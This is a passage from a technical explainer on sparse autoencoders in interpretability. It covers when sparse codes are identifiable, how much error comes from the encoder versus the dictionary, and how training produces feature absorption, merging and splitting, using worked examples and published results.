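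The activation may also contain a part e that is not a sum of concepts, so that x = Dz∗ + e. The same derivation then bounds the error in the codes by (‖x̂ − x‖ + ‖e‖)/√(1 − δ), which does not go to zero even if the reconstruction is exact. An SAE that reproduces e perfectly has to represent it with latents that should be inactive. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) states that finding sparse codes from noisy data is unstable in general, and shows that it can become stable if the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary has a favorable structure.

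### How far the guarantees reach

Do these conditions hold at the sizes that people use? According to Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, the coherence of a large random matrix with n rows and p columns is close to

2√(log p / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions this is 0.21, and their more precise result, which includes a correction term, puts the typical value at about 0.19. The coherence guarantee therefore ends at two or three active latents. SAEs often use 40 or more, and Nelson and colleagues used exactly 40 with a dictionary of this size.

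Choosing better atoms would not extend the guarantee to 40 active latents. The Welch bound, which *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* also gives, sets a minimum coherence for any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. For a dictionary of this size, the minimum is 0.033, so the guarantee can cover at most 15 active latents. Covering 40 would require a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013.

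This does not show that codes with 40 active latents are ambiguous. Cai and Jiang recount that the coherence condition is sharp, meaning that recovery fails for certain matrices that barely violate it. Most matrices are not like these, and with random atoms the spark guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to 384 active latents.

The coherence bound is so pessimistic because it assumes that every pair of atoms overlaps as much as the worst pair out of 8.4 million, and that the signs of the overlaps make all their effects add up. In 768 dimensions, two random atoms typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, and the sign is as likely to be positive as negative. Comparing two codes with 40 active latents each involves 80 atoms. If all have equal weight, the bound allows the other 79 to interfere with any one atom by up to 79 × 0.2, about 16 times that atom's own contribution. With random overlaps,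 the interference is typically √79 × 0.036, about 0.3 times that contribution.

According to random matrix theory, a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions changes the length of a code by a factor between roughly 1 − √(80/768) = 0.68 and 1 + √(80/768) = 1.32. For such a set, the code error is at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times the reconstruction error. For much larger random dictionaries, Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the compressed sensing estimate mentioned earlier to calculate that a million concepts with 100 active at once would need about 920 dimensions, fewer than many language models have. They set an unknown constant in the estimate to 1, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude figure.

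Even with these favorable figures, a good reconstruction leaves a lot of room for error in the code. At an explained variance of 0.9, the squared error is 10%, so the length of the error is about 32% of the length of the original vector. Since random atoms leave lengths roughly unchanged on average, multiplying by 1.5 gives a maximum code error of nearly half the code's own length. The actual error may be much smaller, but an explained variance of 0.9 does not guarantee that the code is close to correct.

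### Why learned atoms are not like random ones

The calculation for random atoms also assumes that the 80 atoms are a typical set, but the latents that fire tend to be those whose directions overlap with the activation. A wrong latent with a large overlap is the kind that can stand in for the right ones. Related concepts also tend to appear in the same text. For example, a text about Quebec is more likely than most to be in French. It seems plausible that a network gives related concepts similar directions. If so, the atoms that most often need to be told apart are the ones that overlap most.

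Nelson and colleagues, citing Zhu and colleagues, note that trained SAEs often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. The rotated dictionary has such pairs too, unlike a random dictionary. Each pair has an absolute cosine similarity close to 1, so the coherence condition requires k to be below about 1 and guarantees nothing. The RIP also fails, because the two atoms nearly cancel when added.

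Opposite pairs are probably less harmful in practice than this suggests. With non-negative latents, the two atoms cancel only if both latents are active at once, which wastes a latent under TopK and raises the penalty under L1. Near-duplicates and combinations like the one in the Quebec example are more worrying, because the wrong code can do as well on sparsity as the true one, or better.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how far the 80 atoms most strongly active for an activation are from preserving lengths. Their measure is the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of the atoms' matrix of inner products. For random atoms it should be about 79/768, or 0.10, and for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M it was 0.18. This suggests more overlap than chance would produce, but an average over 80 eigenvalues is not very sensitive to any one of them. A combination of atoms that cancels completely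 has an eigenvalue of zero and adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the measure.

We could skip these measurements if good reconstruction implied that the atoms don't overlap too much. Makhzani and Frey (2014), who introduced the TopK rule for autoencoders in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, argued for a similar inference. They proved that multiplying the activation by the transposed dictionary and keeping the k largest values finds the true support if the coherence is low enough relative to k and to how much the concepts' strengths vary. They reasoned that since this procedure succeeds once the reconstruction error has gone to zero, the learned dictionary "must be sufficiently incoherent".

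The theorem doesn't work in that direction, and the Quebec example is a counterexample. Multiplying the activation (1, 1) by the transposed dictionary gives (1, 1, 1.41). With k = 1, the SAE keeps the Quebec latent and reconstructs the activation exactly. It also gets (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly right, so its reconstruction error is zero on all four kinds of text. But its coherence is 0.71, and it assigns the wrong support to every text that is both French and legal. (Makhzani and Frey also quote the uniqueness condition without the factor of one half, which makes the guarantee look twice as generous as it is.)

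### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Nelson and colleagues prove a general theorem about how codes can be wrong when the dictionary is right. It covers activations of N numbers, dictionaries of K atoms and at most k active latents per input, where k is at least 2 and at most the smaller of N and K − 2. For any such N, K and k, some dictionary has the following property. If a continuous encoder uses at most k latents per input and, with this dictionary, reconstructs every input to within some error ε, then a second continuous encoder also meets both limits. The two encoders activate different latents on at least some inputs if the reconstructions make any use of a certain plane.

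The proof constructs a dictionary whose first k atoms are coordinate axes. The next two atoms lie in the plane of the last two axes, one tilted slightly inward from each axis. With k = 2, for example, they could point along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The remaining atoms can be any vectors in the k-dimensional space spanned by the k axes, so every reconstruction also lies in that space.

Any point in this space has two codes. One uses the k axes, and the other replaces the last two axes with the two tilted atoms. These atoms span the same plane as the axes they replace, so the second code also needs only k latents. With k = 2, for example, the activation (1, 1) is one unit of each axis, or two thirds of (1, 0.5) plus two thirds of (0.5, 1). We can rewrite all of any encoder's reconstructions in the first way, or all of them in the second, without changing the reconstructions or the error. The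 two rewritten codes have different supports wherever a reconstruction has a component in the plane, so the original encoder must differ from at least one of them there. That one is the second encoder in the theorem.

The theorem shows only that a dictionary with ambiguous codes exists, not that every dictionary is of this kind or that SAEs tend to learn such dictionaries. With 40 active latents, its construction puts all 4,096 atoms in the same 40 of the 768 dimensions. An SAE with this dictionary would lose everything in the other 728 dimensions, and the theorem covers it only because ε can be arbitrarily large. Sparsity rules nothing out here, because 40 latents are enough to reach every point of a 40-dimensional space. The construction also badly violates the spark condition, since two axes and a tilted atom in the same plane are already linearly dependent. Nelson and colleagues describe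 the result as well known in sparse coding, and as part of the reason that field studies conditions on dictionaries.

The proof also allows negative codes, which a ReLU SAE cannot produce. For example, writing (1, 0) with the tilted atoms takes four thirds of (1, 0.5) minus two thirds of (0.5, 1). But the ambiguity remains even when codes cannot be negative. Suppose one dictionary contains the French and legal atoms followed by the three atoms of the rotated dictionary. One ReLU encoder can use only the first two latents and another only the last three, and both reconstruct exactly with at most two active latents. The proof also assumes that the encoder is continuous, which TopK encoders are not, because a latent's value can jump to zero when another overtakes it. This assumption is not essential either, since the rewriting step also works for a discontinuous encoder, although the second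 encoder may then be discontinuous too.

Such ambiguity requires atoms that can replace one another within the sparsity limit. A dictionary of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions has no such atoms, so an activation with an exact code of 40 active latents has no other exact code that sparse. An SAE with that dictionary could still output wrong codes if its encoder fails to find the right ones, but it would then reconstruct the activations inexactly.

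## How much error does the encoder add?

An SAE's encoder computes all latents in one pass, using one linear map and one sparsifier. Suppose the dictionary is correct and has two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The simplest encoder uses the atoms as its weights, so each latent is the overlap between the activation and its own atom. If an input contains only the first concept, at strength 1, the activation is d₁ and the code is

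(d₁·d₁, d₂·d₁) = (1, 0.6)

The second concept is absent, but its latent has a value of 0.6. The reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), so the squared error is 36% of the activation's squared length.

A threshold only partly helps. If the second latent fires only above 0.7, it correctly stays off for this input. But it also stays off when the second concept is present alone at strength 0.5, and it fires wrongly when the first concept has strength 2, because the overlap then contributes 1.2. A negative overlap between atoms makes activations too low. With a cosine of −0.6 and both concepts present at strength 1, each latent activates at only 0.4.

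*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that the transposed dictionary is an optimal encoder for the SAE loss if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons. Even then, this encoder shrinks some true values and loses others. Gao and colleagues start training from this encoder because fewer latents then stop firing, but training can change its weights.

In the two-atom example, training could remove the error by finding the encoder weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). These invert the dictionary, so both latents are exact for every combination of the two concepts. But under superposition a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so it has no such inverse.

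### Correcting the code step by step

Sparse coding algorithms remove the false 0.6 by checking the code against the activation. A standard one, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), starts with a code of zeros and repeats the step

z ← max(0, z + η(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ))

Here x − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct, and multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its overlap with each atom. The step size is η, and the weight of the L1 penalty is λ.

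With η = 1 and λ = 0, the first step on the activation d₁ gives (1, 0.6), which is the output of the transposed encoder. An SAE stops there, but this reconstruction overshoots, so ISTA continues with (0.64, 0), (1, 0.22), (0.87, 0) and (1, 0.08), approaching the true code (1, 0). Researchers often use a faster version called FISTA.

SAEs avoid this work by training one encoder for all inputs, which is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes that per-sample sparse coding could find. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. More training therefore cannot close the gap if the encoder's form is too simple.

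### Why one pass cannot always find the code

Suppose three concepts, "French", "legal" and "medical", have directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and at most two occur together. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, so every activation has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active latents. We can find that code by checking which sector the activation is in.

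A ReLU encoder still cannot compute this code. Suppose first that its "French" latent has weights w and no offset. On purely French text at strength 1, the overlap of w with the activation must be 1. It must stay 1 when we add legal or medical content, so w must have zero overlap with the legal and medical directions. But the three directions sum to zero, so their overlaps with w must also sum to zero. These overlaps sum to 1, so no such w exists, and adding an offset doesn't change this.

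O'Neill and colleagues prove the general version. They consider N concepts in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, where any combination of up to K concepts can occur and K is at least 2. They assume the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so the codes are recoverable in principle. Before the ReLU, the encoder outputs Pz∗, where P = WD∗. As in the example, the encoder can give the right values for every pair of concepts only if P's off-diagonal entries are all zero and its diagonal entries are all nonzero, which would give P rank N. But D∗ maps the codes into only M dimensions, so P's rank cannot exceed M. Therefore, no linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every sparse code.

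The condition that K is at least 2 matters because the transposed encoder makes no error if only one of the three concepts in the plane occurs at a time. It gives 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the others, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0. When two concepts are present, the latent for each of them is 0.5 instead of 1.

O'Neill and colleagues' proof covers ReLU, but TopK and JumpReLU have the same problem. Both leave the values of active latents unchanged, so if the concepts vary in strength, getting these values right still requires the off-diagonal entries to be zero.

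This is a worst-case result about exact recovery. But O'Neill and colleagues note that, for codes drawn at random, earlier theorems show that an encoder close enough to the true dictionary recovers the support with high probability. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) prove in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* that one pass approximately recovers the true values if the weights are highly incoherent, and that accuracy improves as the codes become sparser.

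### The size of the interference

The rank argument also gives a rough idea of how large the errors are. If every latent responds with exactly 1 to its own concept, the root mean square of its responses to the other concepts, averaged over all latents, is at least

√((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

whatever weights the encoder uses. This is the Welch bound again. For 3,072 concepts in 768 dimensions it is 0.031, which seems negligible. But if 60 concepts are active at strength 1 and the signs of the overlaps are random, the total interference in a latent is typically √60 × 0.031, or about 0.24. A threshold can remove most of this from the latents of absent concepts, but it also removes concepts that are present only weakly, and it does not correct the values of the latents that remain active.

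Recovery is much worse without a sparsifier. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) tested this on networks trained on labels that depend on sparse concepts through a compressed projection. The best linear readout recovered a share of the concepts' variance roughly equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of concepts, which would be 25% for 3,072 concepts in 768 dimensions. Supervised sparse decoding recovered nearly all of the variance. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, in their example with a million concepts, a linear readout would need about 20,000 dimensions instead of 920.

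O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts per input. They first trained the encoders on the true codes, so dictionary learning played no role. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored an MCC about 0.1 higher than the usual SAE encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, encoders with a hidden layer still did nearly 10% better than the usual SAE encoder, and optimising the codes separately for each input did best. In a larger version of the first test, with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active concepts per input, the gap was slightly wider.

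Part of the advantage of per-sample optimisation may come from negative values in the test data. The true values in these tests come from a bell curve centered on zero, so about half of the active values are negative, and a ReLU latent cannot represent those. The comparison between the two kinds of encoder is fairer because both end in the same kind of non-linearity.

The results on GPT-2 were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues scored 500 latents from each method with an automated interpretability test similar to Cunningham and colleagues'. The median accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and per-sample sparse coding. If better inference always gave more interpretable latents, per-sample coding should have beaten the SAE. However, it also had the worst reconstruction of the three, and O'Neill and colleagues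 think they probably did not train it well enough.

### Concepts that an encoder cannot separate

The set of codes an SAE encoder is allowed to output also determines the shape of the region of activation space where each latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder as a linear map followed by a move to the nearest point in this set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most k non-zero entries.

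A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates inputs with the concept from all others. The Quebec example used the directions (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "legal" and (1, 1)/√2 for "Quebec". Suppose now that no two of these concepts occur together, that French and legal texts have strength 1 and Quebec texts have strength 0.5, and that some texts contain none of the three. The activation of a Quebec text is (0.35, 0.35), which lies inside the triangle formed by the activations of the other texts, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A latent that is silent at all three corners is silent everywhere in the triangle, so no ReLU latent can fire on the Quebec texts alone.

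TopK can separate them because it keeps only the k largest activations. Suppose k = 1 and the encoder uses the atoms as weights. The Quebec text's overlaps with the three atoms are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5, so only the Quebec latent is active. On French text, the Quebec latent is off because its overlap is 0.71 and the French latent's is 1. According to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK needs concepts to differ in angle but doesn't need a flat boundary to separate them.

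TopK has a different weakness. It uses the same number of latents for every input, but some concepts seem to take up more dimensions than others. For example, Hindupur and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which requires two dimensions, while truth may need only one. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can use more latents for the days of the week than for truth, but TopK cannot adapt in this way.

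Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that SAEs systematically missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. If they are right, two SAEs with similar reconstruction and sparsity can find different concepts simply because they use different sparsifiers. A concept that takes up a whole plane also does not fit the model x = D∗z∗, which gives each concept one direction, so even a perfect sparse coding algorithm would have to split it among several atoms.

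### Bounds on the latent error

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and on sparsity, while the lower bound reflects an error that comes from unstable dynamics between the encoder and decoder. To reduce this instability, the paper adds a "latent self-consistency regularizer" to training without changing the SAE's architecture. It reports consistently better latent recovery on synthetic and real datasets.

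The two-atom example shows one way a code can be unstable. Decoding the false code (1, 0.6) gives (1.36, 0.48), and encoding that with the transposed dictionary gives (1.36, 1.2), so the absent concept now looks twice as strong. If self-consistency means that a code should stay the same when it is decoded and encoded again, a penalty on such changes would discourage this encoder. But the penalty would not detect every wrong code. When reconstruction is exact, as with the rotated dictionary, the encoder receives the same activation both times and returns the same code, even if that code is wrong.

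### Recomputing the codes with a fixed dictionary

We can measure the encoder's share of the error by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing only its codes. Choi, Lim and colleagues did this in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), using artificial activations with 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 concepts, of which about 60 were active at a time. The true directions were random and the concepts occurred independently, which should favor recovery. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on a million activations for five epochs, then froze the dictionaries and used FISTA to find new codes for each input.

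In the table of their results, dictionary similarity is the average cosine between each true direction and its matched atom, and R² is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. The value before each arrow uses the encoder's codes, and the value after it uses the re-optimised codes.

| SAE | Atoms | Dictionary similarity | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.659 → 0.885 |
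| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.633 → 0.872 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 → 0.672 | 0.434 → 0.585 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.268 → 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 | 0.812 → 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 | 0.646 → 0.699 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.403 → 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.400 → 0.423 |

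When the dictionary is nearly right, the encoder causes most of the remaining error. In the smallest ReLU SAE, re-optimising the codes raises the MCC from 0.833 to 0.975. The average number of active latents falls slightly, from 67.4 to 63.8, so a looser sparsity limit does not explain the improvement. That explanation is harder to rule out for the ReLU SAE with 9,216 atoms, where the number of active latents rises from 62.5 to 92.8.

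These encoder errors also make the reconstruction worse. The smallest ReLU SAE leaves 34% of the variance unexplained with its own codes and 11.5% with the re-optimised ones, so about two thirds of its reconstruction error comes from the encoder. We would expect this from the uniqueness conditions for random atoms, since sparse codes that are far apart should give noticeably different activations. Poor reconstruction can therefore be a sign that the codes are wrong, at least when the dictionary is good.

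Reconstruction is much less informative when we don't know whether the dictionary is good. With 9,216 atoms and their own encoders, the ReLU and TopK SAEs reconstruct almost equally well (R² of 0.434 and 0.403). But their MCCs are 0.555 and 0.048, so the ReLU SAE has partly recovered the concepts and the TopK SAE has recovered almost none of them.

### When a better encoder does not help

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also replaced the encoder but got a different result. They tested whether SAEs still recover concepts that occur in new combinations. For example, the training texts might combine French with legal content and legal content with medical content, while the test texts combine French with medical content. All three concepts appear in the training texts, but an encoder that has learned to use legal content as a sign of French will make mistakes.

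Their concepts had values between 0 and 1, and a classifier used the codes to decide whether one particular concept was above 0.5. They varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. They also ran FISTA with the true dictionary as an upper limit on performance. Its MCC was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, where classification accuracy was about 97%. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the concepts, however many there were in the tested range.

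With 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, a classical method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates improved from an MCC of about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples. The SAEs did much worse, even with more training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the remaining difference an amortisation gap, but this comparison alone does not show how much of it comes from the encoder, because the two methods also learned different dictionaries.

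To separate encoder error from dictionary error, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary fixed and compared its encoder with FISTA, started either from zero or from the encoder's code. Neither version meaningfully improved recovery. The learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and the researchers conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck.

Dictionary quality explains the apparent conflict with the large gains in Choi and colleagues' test. Their gains are large when dictionary similarity is about 0.97 or higher, smaller at around 0.8, and close to zero below 0.4. With a bad dictionary, FISTA finds a better way to build the activation from the wrong directions, so its codes still describe the wrong things. Choi and colleagues also conclude that re-optimising the codes helps little when dictionary recovery is poor.

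The experiments don't show why the dictionaries in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests were so much worse. Their task may be harder. The test with 100 concepts had fewer than five dimensions per active concept, compared with nearly 13 for Choi and colleagues, and the training data left out some combinations.

A bad encoder can also damage the dictionary during training, so the two sources of error are not independent. A gradient step on the squared error moves each atom in proportion to its latent's value multiplied by x − x̂. In the two-atom example, x − x̂ is (−0.36, −0.48), so a small step moves the first atom from its correct value, (1, 0), to something like (0.96, −0.05). Training would also adjust the encoder, so the atom may not keep moving away from the correct value.

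Choi and colleagues suspect this is one reason SAEs trained from different random starts disagree, and their method, ConSDL, uses per-sample sparse coding throughout training. But better inference may not be enough. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classical method also uses FISTA throughout training, yet at 5,000 concepts its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions.

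Nobody can run the test with the true dictionary on real language models, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, average accuracy was 95.79% with the classical method, 94.63% with a TopK SAE and 95.62% with the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the SAE and the raw activations tied at 92.21%, and the classical method reached 92.38%. These differences are small, and the experiment did not hold out known combinations of concepts for testing. A classifier can also combine several latents, so it can be accurate even if no single latent matches a concept.

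### Does amortisation cause the other familiar defects?

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the shared encoder causes several defects that people usually study separately. One is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples of it because a more specific latent fires instead. Another is splitting, in which several latents each represent part of what one latent could represent. They also consider dead latents, which never fire, and dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs.

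Sun and colleagues report that these defects trade off against each other during training and that greater sparsity usually makes several of them worse. They attribute this to using one encoder for every input. To test this explanation, they tried non-amortised inference, which optimises each code separately, and semi-amortised inference. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) defines a semi-amortised model as one that predicts a solution but also uses the objective being optimised, usually over several steps. Both types of inference significantly reduced the defects. Sun and colleagues also propose LocA-SAE, a compromise that groups latents with similar directions and needs less computation.

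This is evidence that amortisation contributes to the defects, but having fewer absorbed or dead latents does not necessarily mean the codes are closer to the true values. Better inference also cannot correct an objective that gives the wrong code a better score, as sparsity does in the Quebec example. On a French legal contract, a less thorough encoder might have left "French" and "legal" active.

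## Why can training reward the wrong features?

The loss can favor a wrong dictionary as well as a wrong code. More data and better optimisation then only bring the SAE closer to the wrong dictionary. This can happen even when two concepts are at right angles, if one never occurs without the other.

### How a specific concept absorbs a general one

The word "short" starts with S. Suppose a network represents the general concept "starts with S" (the parent) by a direction p and the specific concept "short" (the child) by a direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. If we ignore everything else about these words, the activation is p + c for "short" and p for any other word that starts with S.

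We can compare the true dictionary, with atoms p and c, to one with atoms p and (p + c)/√2.

| Word | Activation | Code, true atoms | L0 and L1 | Code, merged atom | L0 and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | p | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| "short" | p + c | (1, 1) | 2 and 2 | (0, √2) | 1 and √2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. The merged dictionary is sparser on "short" and equally sparse on "sun", so it scores better on any objective that rewards sparsity. Its first latent looks like a "starts with S" latent but does not activate on "short", which is called absorption.

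With two latents, the sparsest dictionary for "French" and "legal" was the true one, because each concept sometimes occurred alone. Here "short" never occurs alone, so no input requires an atom that points along c.

A ReLU encoder with weights p − c and √2·c computes the merged codes exactly, so the encoder does not cause the problem. Per-sample sparse coding would find the same codes, because the two atoms are linearly independent and so each activation has only one exact code.

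Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an SAE can also reach this solution gradually. They give the parent latent the encoder weights p − δc and the child latent the atom c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is exact for every δ. On "short" the parent latent is 1 − δ and the child latent is 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises. Part of this drop comes from the child's atom growing longer, which many SAEs prevent by fixing the length of their atoms. But with atoms of length one, the sum of the latents is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss.

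Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations with four perpendicular concepts. One concept was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the 5% concepts occurred only with the 25% concept, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for this pair and still recovered the other two.

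In this experiment, the parent latent does not activate on a fifth of the inputs that contain its concept. Its correlation with the concept is still 0.87, and since the other three latents each have a correlation of 1, the MCC is 0.97. The MCC can therefore be high even when one of the concepts has been absorbed.

The parent latent has exactly the right direction but the wrong activation pattern. The child latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its atom is 45 degrees away from the child's direction. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, states more generally that recovering a concept's direction does not imply recovering its activation pattern, or the reverse. The two recoveries coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single concept dominates each event. The paper also finds that concepts merge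 and split because of the sparse reconstruction objective itself, so these failures don't depend on limited data or poor optimisation. In its model, absorption arises in sequence because the latents selected earlier change what is left to reconstruct.

Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 1.00 on the parent alone but at only 0.67 when both were present. When they also varied the parent's strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22 with the child present and the parent at strength 1, and not at all with the parent at strength 0.75. Someone who reads only the strongest examples of such a latent would probably never notice these weak or missing activations.

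Under a TopK loss, absorption frees a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere, even though the loss doesn't directly reward using fewer latents than the limit. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with BatchTopK, in a test with 12 concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that existing SAEs, including those trained with objectives designed for hierarchies, failed to capture hierarchical concepts faithfully.

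### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word as the concept, because they could check its correct value for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. For each letter, they used the activations on the new word to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from a single direction. They compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

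None of the SAEs matched the probes. In the sparsest ones, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the least sparse ones, the opposite was true.

One SAE on layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that detected words starting with S (F1 of 0.81). It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the "starts with S" probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which fired on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But this latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

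To test whether the model uses that part of the atom, the researchers set latents to zero and measured the effect on the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. On "short", the "short" latent had a far larger effect than any other. When they removed the probe direction from its atom before setting the latent to zero, the effect disappeared.

This result also helps to answer an objection to the idea of absorption, which is that if "starts with S" always accompanies "short", then "short, including its first letter" is the true concept and the SAE has found it. The model appears to read the first letter of "short" from the same direction as the first letter of other S-words. A description with a shared "starts with S" concept captures this, whereas the SAE's codes obscure it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* makes a point related to the objection, that one can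 treat general concepts such as "blue" as combinations of specialised ones such as "blue circle" and "blue square".

To measure how often absorption occurs, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of a letter's main latents were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its atom pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

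The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. It covers only spelling, a concept with a very clear hierarchy, so we can't infer from it how often other concepts are absorbed.

### Merging frequent combinations

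Training can favor a merged atom even when the concepts don't form a hierarchy. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that sparsity rewards an SAE for learning frequent combinations of concepts, sometimes instead of rare concepts.

Suppose "French", "legal" and "medical" have perpendicular directions and strength 1. French and legal content often occur together, while medical content is rare and occurs alone. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each concept. It could also learn one for texts that are only French, one for texts that are only legal and one for texts that are both, with none for medical texts. The latent for French legal texts reduces the L1 norm on each of them from 2 to 1.41. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, this lowers the loss by about 0.059 per text. Each medical text now has a squared error of 1 instead of a penalty of 0.1, which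 raises the loss by 0.9. The second solution therefore has the lower total loss if French legal texts are more than about 15 times as common as medical ones.

A wider SAE may not fix this. If French and legal content always combine in the same proportions, a fourth latent would represent "medical". But Till points out that if the proportions vary, extra latents may represent further mixtures of French and legal content.

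In the limit, adding latents makes the problem worse. If every atom has length one, the L1 norm of an exact code is at least the length of the activation, and a single atom pointing in the activation's direction reaches this minimum. An SAE with one latent for every distinct activation would therefore have perfect reconstruction and the best possible L0 and L1, as a reader's comment under Till's post also notes. But this SAE would be a lookup table of the training data and would not separate any concepts.

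### Splitting

Comparing SAEs of different sizes reveals splitting. Till gives an example from Bricken and colleagues' SAEs. An SAE with 512 latents had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 had one latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that the larger SAE may be getting closer to the true features, which could be even more specific. Till thinks the network might instead have separate concepts for "the", "mathematics" and "topology", and that a wider SAE has room for more combinations of them. Both explanations predict more specific latents as the SAE grows, and we can't tell from better reconstruction which is right.

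Some evidence suggests that a single SAE latent can combine several concepts. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first one and split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". However, the second SAE has the same kind of objective as the first, so the parts it finds aren't necessarily true concepts either.

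Splitting can also be fairly harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both had a clearly higher F1 than one that used only the better latent. A person can find both latents and combine them. With absorption, however, the missing cases are spread over latents for individual words, where nobody would know to look.

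### Hedging when latents run out

Merging and absorption make the code sparser. Hedging instead reduces the reconstruction error when an SAE has too few latents for the concepts in the data. It mixes correlated concepts, even if neither implies the other.

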